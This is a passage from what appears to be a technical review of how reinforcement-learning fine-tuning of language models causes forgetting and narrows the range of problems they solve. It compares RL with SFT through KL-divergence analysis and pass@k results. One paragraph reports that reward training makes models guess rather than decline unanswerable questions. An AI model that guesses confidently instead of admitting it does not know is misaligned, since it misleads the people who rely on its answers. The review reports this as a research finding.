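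The other exception is DAPO-Qwen-32B, which gained 46 points on both MATH500 and the 2024 AIME competition but fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 52.1 to 25.5 on HaluEval. The starting IFEval score looks doubtful, because it is higher than the 79.1 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developers trained specifically to follow instructions. If the true starting score was lower, the loss was smaller. But the model did worse on all four tests that need little reasoning, so some loss is likely.

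*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also makes models less willing to decline questions that have no answer, such as a mathematics problem that leaves out a necessary number. This is unsurprising given the usual reward. If a model has a one in ten chance of guessing the answer to a hard problem, a guess earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. GRPO therefore makes lucky guesses more likely and honest refusals less likely, as if the refusals were wrong answers. If every training problem has a solution, the model is never trained on a case where declining is right.

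*The Hallucination Tax* counters the shift towards guessing by adding artificial unanswerable problems to the training. This is another way of practising the ability at risk, and it works by changing what the reward covers. A KL penalty would only discourage the shift.

### Counting answers lost and gained

A model's average score can stay the same even when its abilities change a lot. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test correctly before training, and questions 1 to 4 and 8 to 10 afterwards. It scores 70% both times, but it now gets three questions wrong that it used to get right, and three right that it used to get wrong. Someone who relied on the model for question 5 is worse off, even though it can now answer question 9.

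Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted such changes in nearly 30 pairs of models, on about 100 groups of questions. They call the share of questions that went from right to wrong "forgetting" and the share that went from wrong to right "backward transfer". The change in average score is backward transfer minus forgetting, which is zero in the example because both are 30%.

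Guessing also changes answers. Two independent guesses on a four-option question go from right to wrong 0.25 × 0.75 = 19% of the time, though nobody has forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the changes they would expect from chance. On a test with k options, their estimate is

forgetting by chance = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The first part estimates how many questions the model guessed correctly before training, and the second is the chance of getting them wrong afterwards. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no answers improve, raw forgetting is 10%. The estimate for chance is 0.2 ÷ 3 × 0.3 = 2%, which leaves 8%. (They give about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

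The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, which isn't true of a model that gets a question right on half its attempts. If that model answers twice without any training in between, there is a 25% chance that the first answer is right and the second wrong. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and recommend averaging over several runs.

In one study, reasoning training that started from base models produced large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was generally low (under 10% of questions), but it was moderate for general knowledge and high (over 20%) for questions about culture. An average over all subjects would hide this pattern. The paper also cautions that the model may still be able to give a lost answer if the question is asked differently.

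Their results don't isolate reinforcement learning, because they pooled it with SFT after seeing similar patterns in both. Two of the models trained by reinforcement learning behaved very differently from each other. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct forgot a good deal in many subjects, mostly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Intellect-2-32B lost and gained little. It improved almost nowhere even on the mathematics it was trained for, so its stability is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a skill without damaging others.

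Harmon and colleagues also tried averaging a model's weights from before and after training, the remedy that worked best for Lin and colleagues on RLHF, but it didn't reliably help. For two of the three models, adding even a small share of the earlier weights made the model worse. Harmon and colleagues suspect that these models had moved too far from their starting points for averaging to work. The three cases involved SFT or further pretraining, so whether averaging helps after RLVR remains open.

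### Knowledge, behaviour and format

Most of these tests measure whether an answer is right. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) also measures how a model behaves by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. It combines 28 existing tests into three groups. These cover what a model can do, such as recalling facts and reasoning in several languages; what it tends to do, such as refusing or writing at length; and execution, which includes keeping to a format, using tools and remembering commitments over a conversation. The paper reports each change as a percentage of the starting score, so a fall from 80 to 72 is a loss of 10%.

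Testing only a few abilities can miss a capability tax, because some abilities can improve while others decline. After further training on legal data, an 80B Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a test of general knowledge and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

The main experiments applied SFT and DPO to seven instruction-tuned models. In a matched comparison, SFT lowered scores by 12.7% on average and DPO by 2.7%. A smaller experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on about 41,000 legal examples, and scores fell by around 4% on average. Knowledge and default behaviour changed little, but the Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format. The reward came from a learned model of good legal answers, so this is only indirect evidence about RLVR.

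CapTrack also shows that deciding which changes count as losses takes judgement. It counts shorter answers as forgetting, although many users would welcome them, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can be desirable. Refusals are even harder to classify. CapTrack records a loss of willingness to answer when a model more often declines a task with missing information, whereas *The Hallucination Tax* records a loss when models decline unanswerable questions too rarely. A single change in behaviour could therefore improve a model's result on one measure and worsen it on the other.

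### When losses appear

Longer training gives a model more opportunity to drift, and Phan and colleagues saw the loss in perception grow over their run. But training length doesn't explain why the studies differ. Phan and colleagues used about 32,000 sampled answers over 500 steps. Huan and colleagues found no loss on any test outside mathematics after 140 steps, which used over a million sampled answers if their batch size of 512 counts questions. Losses may also be temporary. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that in supervised training on long solutions, scores outside the trained domain can fall at first and then recover, so a test partway through can overstate the lasting damage. It is unclear whether the same happens in RLVR.

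The match between the training data and the other task seems to matter more. The clearest loss in Phan and colleagues' experiment was on a task where long reasoning helps little. When they rewarded written reasoning on a similar task, the model gradually shortened its reasoning from several hundred characters to almost none. In Harmon and colleagues' comparison, models trained on code alone forgot a lot, partly because they answered ordinary questions inside Python programs, while models trained on a broader mix forgot less.

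Larger models do not reliably forget less. Harmon and colleagues found that they usually did, but Thede and colleagues saw no consistent pattern between 4B and 80B parameters. In Huan and colleagues' comparison, the largest model trained by reinforcement learning had the worst losses of the models trained that way.

The starting checkpoint affects both how much a model's abilities change and how much its scores change. A base model has little instruction-following skill to lose, and it can gain many points just by learning to present its answers. Huan and colleagues' successful run started from such a model. A model that already follows instructions has fewer of these gains to offset any damage. Every model in CapTrack had already been through instruction training. None of these experiments varied the starting checkpoint while keeping the data and reward the same, so its share of the difference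 in results is unknown.

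## Why does reinforcement learning usually forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

When Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised scores on tasks that need little reasoning, while SFT on long solutions lowered them. Lambert describes an earlier experiment by Chu and colleagues that found a wider gap. They trained a model to navigate city streets by answering with compass directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised its per-step accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

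The difference in forgetting could arise simply because one run changed the model more than the other. A short run with small updates causes little forgetting, but the model also learns little from it. A fair comparison therefore has to measure forgetting and learning together.

### Forgetting at equal performance

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They trained some copies using GRPO, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, and the others using SFT on the same prompts. For SFT, stronger models had written correct answers to the mathematics prompts (DeepSeek R1) and chemistry prompts (GPT-4o). They then tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming,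 and plotted the best trade-off each method could reach between the new task and the old ones.

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly level with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss on the old ones. A 7B robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers. SFT on the chemistry questions gave similar trade-off curves for 3B, 7B and 14B models.

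Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same result with other models and tasks in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1B to 8B parameters that could already follow instructions. The training task was instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in score across the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. For SFT, they used answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and removed the wrong ones.

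The table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points relative to the starting model. A negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model and training | Countdown: gain / loss | MMLU: gain / loss | IFEval: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
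| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |

On Countdown, GRPO improved both models more than twice as much as SFT did, with no forgetting on average. The comparison is less clear for instruction following, because SFT produced both larger gains and more forgetting.

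Some of the SFT losses are so large that they probably come partly from changes in how the model answers. Chen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary conversation by having a judge compare the model's replies with GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown, and none after SFT on Countdown. A model that had only lost some knowledge would still win occasionally, so this one had probably stopped writing normal replies.

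### Two directions of KL divergence

One explanation starts from the KL divergence each method minimises. A KL divergence averages over samples from the first of its two distributions, so their order matters. If π is the model in training and π* is its target, the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's answers, while the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), averages over the model's own.

In SFT, the target is the distribution of the supplied answers. For one prompt, the loss is the average of −ln π(y) over those answers. Adding and subtracting the average of ln π*(y) gives

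−E*[ln π(y)] = E*[ln(π*(y)/π(y))] − E*[ln π*(y)] = KL(π* ‖ π) + H(π*)

where E* is an average over the supplied answers. H(π*), their entropy, measures how varied they are. It doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is again the starting model. The best policy is π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

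r(y) = β · [ln π*(y) − ln π₀(y) + ln Z]

Substituting this into J cancels the two ln π₀ terms and leaves

J = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · ln Z

The last term is fixed, so maximising the objective minimises the reverse KL.

Forward KL becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the target contains, so minimising it encourages the model to cover the whole target. Regions where the model puts no probability add nothing to reverse KL, so a model can do well on it by concentrating on one part of the target and abandoning the rest. That seems likely to cause forgetting, which at first sight makes the experimental results harder to explain.

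Chen and colleagues tested this reasoning with a simulation in which bell curves on a number line represent abilities. The target has a large hump centred at −3 for old knowledge and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old hump and compared the two methods once overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9.

When the model was a single bell curve, the usual reasoning held. The curve had to move away from the old knowledge to reach the new task, and it lost slightly less overlap with the old knowledge under forward KL (0.64) than under reverse KL (0.70). The result reversed when the model started with two humps, one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5. Forward KL stretched the spare hump and pulled probability from the old one, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. Reverse KL moved the spare hump to the new task and left the old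 one largely intact.

Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the second case because it can already produce many kinds of behaviour. But each hump in the simulation has its own adjustable position and width, which makes it easier to change one without changing the others than in a language model, which uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the researchers moved the new task further from the spare hump. This suggests that reinforcement learning has less of an advantage when the new task is unlike anything the model already does.

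### The nearest way to be right

Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so the derivation above doesn't cover their runs. They argue that a task usually has many successful policies, and that training on the model's own answers leads to one close to the original model.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, both of which are correct, and is wrong the other 50%. Throwing away its wrong answers leaves A and B in the same proportions, 0.8 and 0.2. The reverse KL of this new policy from the starting model is

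0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

No other policy that is always correct is closer to the starting model. For any such policy q, the reverse KL from the starting model equals its reverse KL from the 0.8/0.2 policy plus ln 2, and KL divergence can't be negative. If a teacher always writes B, a student that copies it perfectly has a reverse KL from the starting model of ln(1/0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.30. Both policies score 100%, but the student's reverse KL is more than three times that of the 0.8/0.2 policy.

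Each step of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 resembles this filtering, because the model samples answers and the update moves it towards the distribution of the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to the always-correct policy nearest the start if the model can fit the filtered answers almost exactly each time and the set of distributions it can represent has a certain simple shape. They acknowledge that the second condition doesn't generally hold for neural networks. Small gradient steps also behave differently from exact fitting. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, the first step raises A's score four times as much as B's, since A comes up four times as often. A's lead grows, and training may end close to a policy of always answering A. That policy is at a distance of ln 2.5, or 0.92, from the start, still much closer than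 always answering B.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

To test whether distance matters, Shenfeld and colleagues chose a task small enough to train on thousands of times. They took a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. SFT trained the network on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

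The KL divergence between the starting network and the trained one, measured only on digits, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve fitted to the runs accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Two SFT labelling schemes gave different trade-offs between the tasks, but their runs fell on the same KL curve. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58.

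The researchers ran two more tests on the digits with different SFT labels. In the first, they drew labels from the starting network's own probabilities with the wrong digits removed, the equivalent of the 0.8/0.2 policy. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, they used SFT to train a new network on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning, and the new network matched its teacher on both tasks. At least in this setting, SFT forgets more because of the answers it usually trains on, and changing those answers can remove the disadvantage.

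The evidence from language models is weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71, which they attribute to noise in their estimates, and they didn't repeat the oracle test on these models. They also say they don't know why a larger change on the new task disrupts old abilities.

The proof concerns KL(trained ‖ start), but the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was KL(start ‖ trained), with the proof's version close behind at an R² of 0.93. KL(start ‖ trained) is infinite for a policy that is always correct, because that policy gives zero probability to wrong answers the starting model sometimes writes. Real models keep some chance of error, which makes it finite. Suppose two policies are each wrong 1% of the time. One keeps the correct answers A and B in their old proportions, and the other answers B 98% of the time and A 1%. KL(start ‖ trained) is 1.6 for the first and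 3.2 for the second, and KL(trained ‖ start) ranks them in the same order. The proof makes the empirical law plausible but doesn't establish it.

The law also seems to conflict with the vision-language results of Phan and colleagues. Training on reasoning damaged a model's ability to find objects in pictures, and a penalty on the training prompts may not reflect such damage. The law and these results can both hold. Shenfeld and colleagues compared many runs on the same new task and found that models that changed more also forgot more. A small change on the new task could still damage other abilities, which is a reason to measure change outside the trained domain as well, as the distillation study OPDArena does.

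Chen and colleagues checked the law on two small models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(start ‖ trained) and forgetting, across 18 combinations of model, method and task. Much of the weakness comes from pooling the tasks. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, so values from different tasks aren't directly comparable. For the 1B Llama model, GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 70.6 with no forgetting, while SFT on instruction following produced a KL of 61.1 and a loss of 26.2 points elsewhere. Calculated separately for each task from their published numbers, the correlation is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other tasks.

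Even those higher figures mostly reflect the contrast between GRPO, which moved the models little, and SFT, which moved them a lot. The law predicts forgetting less well among SFT runs. On general knowledge, SFT on the 1B Llama model's own answers produced a smaller KL than SFT on the 70B model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). Distance from the starting model is a warning sign within one task, but it can't replace testing the old abilities.

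### Fresh answers or wrong answers?

GRPO and SFT use answers from different sources, and GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, whereas SFT only raises the probability of right ones. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), Lai, Zhao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, in models that handle images and text, but they explained it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai and Zhao's explanation as learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues describe it as a restraining effect of how the algorithm calculates advantages.

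Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences by training on the chemistry questions in four ways:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own fresh answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just written. SimPO learns from pairs, raising the probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one. The two methods that used fresh answers had similar trade-offs and changed the model less than SFT did, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore made little difference on this task.

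Chen and colleagues' results with REINFORCE mostly agree. REINFORCE doesn't calculate advantages, so with a reward of 1 or 0, a wrong answer contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. It still forgot far less than SFT, but it often learned less too, which makes low forgetting easier to achieve. In the best-matched case, the Llama model on instruction following, REINFORCE and GRPO gained similar amounts (17.8 and 18.4 points), but REINFORCE lost 7.7 points elsewhere, while GRPO lost 3.4. The way GRPO weights answers may therefore reduce forgetting somewhat, although most of the difference from SFT remains without it.

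The KL penalty wasn't the main cause either. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero, and the trade-offs were similar except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

The researchers then tested whether the answers could be sampled just once, from the starting model. SFT on the correct ones still caused severe forgetting. This seems to conflict with a simple reading of the KL theory, because filtering the starting model's answers gives a sample from the nearest correct distribution, yet the trained models ended up far from the start. On instruction following, the 1B Llama model had moved by 52.4, compared with 2.6 after GRPO. A likely reason is that the researchers had at most five saved answers per prompt and went through them twice, which pushes a model to reproduce those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. Lower learning rates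 reduced both the forgetting and the gains, and other evidence also suggests that the learning rate strongly affects forgetting.

Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data worked much better. On Qwen 2.5 models at 1.5B and 7B, it matched or exceeded the target accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers, with mild or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also came close to GRPO. Developers may get most of the protection against forgetting without generating new answers at every step, the part of reinforcement learning that takes the most compute.

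### Changes inside the model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference in the models' internal activations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems, either with GRPO or with SFT on a 32B model's solutions. The 7B model's score on a common-sense test fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after GRPO.

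To compare the models, they used a sparse crosscoder, a network that learns to describe the activations of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate set of weights for reconstructing each model's activations. If w is the size of those weights, the score

w(trained) ÷ [w(start) + w(trained)]

is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for one found only in the trained model. Most features scored about 0.5 under both kinds of training. SFT also produced a substantial number above 0.8 and left others almost unused, while GRPO produced few at either extreme. Many of the most distinctive SFT features appeared early and stayed, whereas those from GRPO kept changing until late in training.

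This fits the view that reinforcement learning makes a smaller change to what the model already contains, but the runs also differed in learning rate. Shi and colleagues used 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for GRPO, a fifty-fold difference that could by itself produce much of the contrast. This objection applies less to the behavioural results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for the two methods.

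Shi and colleagues also identified a small group of features (50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B) that, after GRPO, were more active on questions only the trained model got right. On those questions, switching the features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the time. Strengthening them in the starting models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the errors. They conclude that the features cause the model's abilities to carry over to other tasks.

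Shi and colleagues chose the questions in a way that makes these numbers look stronger than they are. They used only questions that the trained model had got right and the starting model had got wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score or raise the starting model's. Random guessing would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The effects also appeared on two tests that played no part in choosing the features, which is better evidence, but the questions there were selected in the same way. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen features would help show how much these particular ones matter.

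### Protecting only the correct answers

Training on fresh answers doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a severe loss under ordinary GRPO. The researchers trained Qwen3 models first on mathematics, then on general conversation, with a reward model grading the replies. During the second stage, the 0.6B model's average on three mathematics tests fell from 45.9% to 4.1%. That stage was long, with nearly seven passes through the conversation prompts, and its reward didn't depend on mathematics performance.

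Their remedy, CoKL (Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization), begins by splitting the usual penalty into three parts. If the starting model is right with probability Z₀ and the current model with probability Z, then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = KL(Z₀ ‖ Z) + Z₀ · KL(π₀⁺ ‖ π⁺) + (1 − Z₀) · KL(π₀⁻ ‖ π⁻)

where π⁺ is the distribution over correct answers only and π⁻ the distribution over wrong ones. The first part penalises any change in accuracy, including an improvement. The last part discourages the model from changing its mistakes. CoKL keeps only KL(π₀⁺ ‖ π⁺), which preserves the proportions among correct answers.

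In the example with answers A and B, suppose training raises the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.72 and that of B from 0.1 to 0.18. The full penalty is 0.51, even though the model has only become more accurate. The CoKL penalty is zero because A is still four times as likely as B. If both answers had ended at 0.45, the CoKL penalty would be 0.19.

A full KL penalty provably keeps the best policy below perfect accuracy whenever the starting model makes mistakes. For a model that starts at 50%, with β = 1, the best accuracy is 71% under forward KL and 73% under reverse KL. With β = 0.1, these rise to 95% and over 99.9%, so the loss of accuracy can be small in practice. The proof also assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, whereas in the language-model experiments the reward applied to conversation and the penalty to mathematics.

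To apply CoKL, the researchers sampled eight answers to each of 512 mathematics problems before conversation training and discarded the problems where all eight were wrong. During training, the update raises the probability of the saved correct answers and lowers the probability of the current model's correct answers by a matching amount. If both sets come from the same distribution, the two effects cancel on average.

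The table compares CoKL with two other ways of using the saved problems. Each cell gives the mathematics average in per cent, then the reward model's score for conversation.

| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before conversation training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| GRPO on conversation alone | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| With a full forward KL penalty | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
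| With SFT on saved correct answers | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
| With CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

All three methods recovered much, but not all, of the lost mathematics performance. CoKL's advantage was mainly in conversation. It scored five points higher than SFT on the saved answers at 0.6B, but the two were almost level at 4B. A full reverse KL penalty did much worse, and at 4B it left the mathematics average at 23.6%, below the result with no protection. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using only the 1.7B model.

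CoKL protects accuracy even though its formula doesn't penalise a fall in accuracy. If A and B dropped to 0.08 and 0.02, their proportions would be unchanged and the penalty would be zero. Part of the protection comes from problems where all eight of the current model's answers are wrong. There is then nothing to lower, so the update only raises the probability of the saved correct answers. This happened for 16% of the groups of answers at 0.6B and 3% at 4B. The rest of the protection may come from continued practice on mathematics, which all three methods provide, and choosing among them made almost no difference at 4B.

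## Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of problems a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at some problems within the task it trains, even while the model's score on that task rises. Suppose a model answers one mathematics question correctly on 50% of its attempts and a harder one on 5%, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The table gives pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, averaged over the two questions.

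| Attempts (k) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 27.5% | 50.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% |
| After RLVR | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The original model does better than the reinforcement-learning-trained model when each gets three or more attempts at a problem, provided that something can pick out the right answer, such as a set of tests for a program.

### Base models that caught up

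Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many released models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7B to 32B with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. The largest k on these benchmarks was between 128 and 1,024. They also compared two code models (7B and 14B) and a 7B vision-language model with their starting models, which had already been through post-training.

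The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones.

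They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO. The table shows how its scores changed on held-out competition problems from Omni-MATH and on the easier MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
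| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 training steps added 14.9 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added 3.2 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. On MATH500, pass@256 rose before it fell, so the base model doesn't always lead at large k. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256.

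Adding a small KL penalty to GRPO made the narrowing worse. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 fell well below its level without the penalty. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, until its answers were as varied as the base model's, recovered only a little of the lost range.

### Which questions miss out

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, before and after RLVR. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2% for the smaller model and from 54.9% to 63.6% for the larger. Pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 97.0% for the smaller model, a difference of one question, and stayed at 95.8% for the larger.

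The 1.5B model improved most on questions of medium difficulty. Its average accuracy rose by 36.6 points on training questions it had originally solved 65 to 128 times in 256 attempts, by 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times, and by 0.5 points on those it had never solved.

Kim and colleagues trace this to GRPO, under which a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. With eight answers per group, 97% of groups contain at least one correct answer if the model solves the question 35% of the time, but only 8% do if it solves the question 1% of the time. Updates from easier questions keep changing the same weights and may make the rare correct solution even rarer. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RLVR helps if the model's most common answer is correct, and harms if the correct answer is present but less common.

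Kim and colleagues' figures are more consistent with RLVR doing little to improve performance on the hardest questions than with their description of those questions as sacrificed. Of 18 test questions that the 1.5B model had solved one to four times, three dropped to zero after RLVR. Three could be chance, because a question with a true success rate of 2 in 256 would score zero in 256 new attempts about 13% of the time even without training. The small average gains on the hardest training questions are also evidence against a general loss.

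Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the narrowing more directly with the number puzzle Countdown, because a program can list every solution to it. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29% between steps 50 and 275, while the share of all possible solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

Most of the loss occurred at the opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". For openings that the late model rarely chose, it completed a solution of that kind less than 2% of the time when left alone, and 21% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening. The early model managed only 11% with the same help. The model had become better at solutions that it had almost stopped trying. Blending some of its later layers with the weights from step 50 increased the share of solutions found by 37%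 without lowering pass@1. (The same concentration of probability can make a model overconfident.)

This narrowing is relative to an early checkpoint. In 256 attempts, the model solved 60% of the puzzles at step 50 and 39% at step 275. The base model solved only 23% and seldom wrote an answer in a valid format.

### Were the base models guessing?

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

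Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were reaching correct answers by luck by reading their solutions to the hardest questions, which the models solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, excluding one unclear case, the figures were five of six and four of six. The code results followed the same pattern as the mathematics results, and a program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck.

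Yue and colleagues found that DAPO-Qwen-32B's base model overtook it on AIME when they counted only answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. An 8B reasoning model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

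Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Sound attempts then get an average GRPO advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, even though the grading program checks only the answer. The argument requires each group of attempts to include both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover questions on which every attempt fails.

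Guessing probably explains part of the base models' lead on AIME at very large k, but it is a poor explanation for the code results or for the valid solutions that Yue and colleagues found by hand.

### Longer and better-targeted training

NVIDIA researchers reported that ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, 2025), which trains for many more steps than usual, could extend the range of problems a model solves. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models began to explore. NVIDIA says the method expanded the models' "reasoning boundaries". Wen and colleagues write that the team saw new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, samples many more answers per problem to address the plateaus that long training reaches.

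Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a reason why narrowing might come first and expansion later. In their analysis, the expected change in an option's score is proportional to its probability times its advantage, if the advantages average to zero. Suppose a model has three ways to begin a solution:

- a decent opening, which it chooses 50% of the time and which succeeds on 60% of attempts
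- a useless opening, which it chooses 49% of the time
- an excellent opening, which it chooses 1% of the time and which succeeds on 90% of attempts

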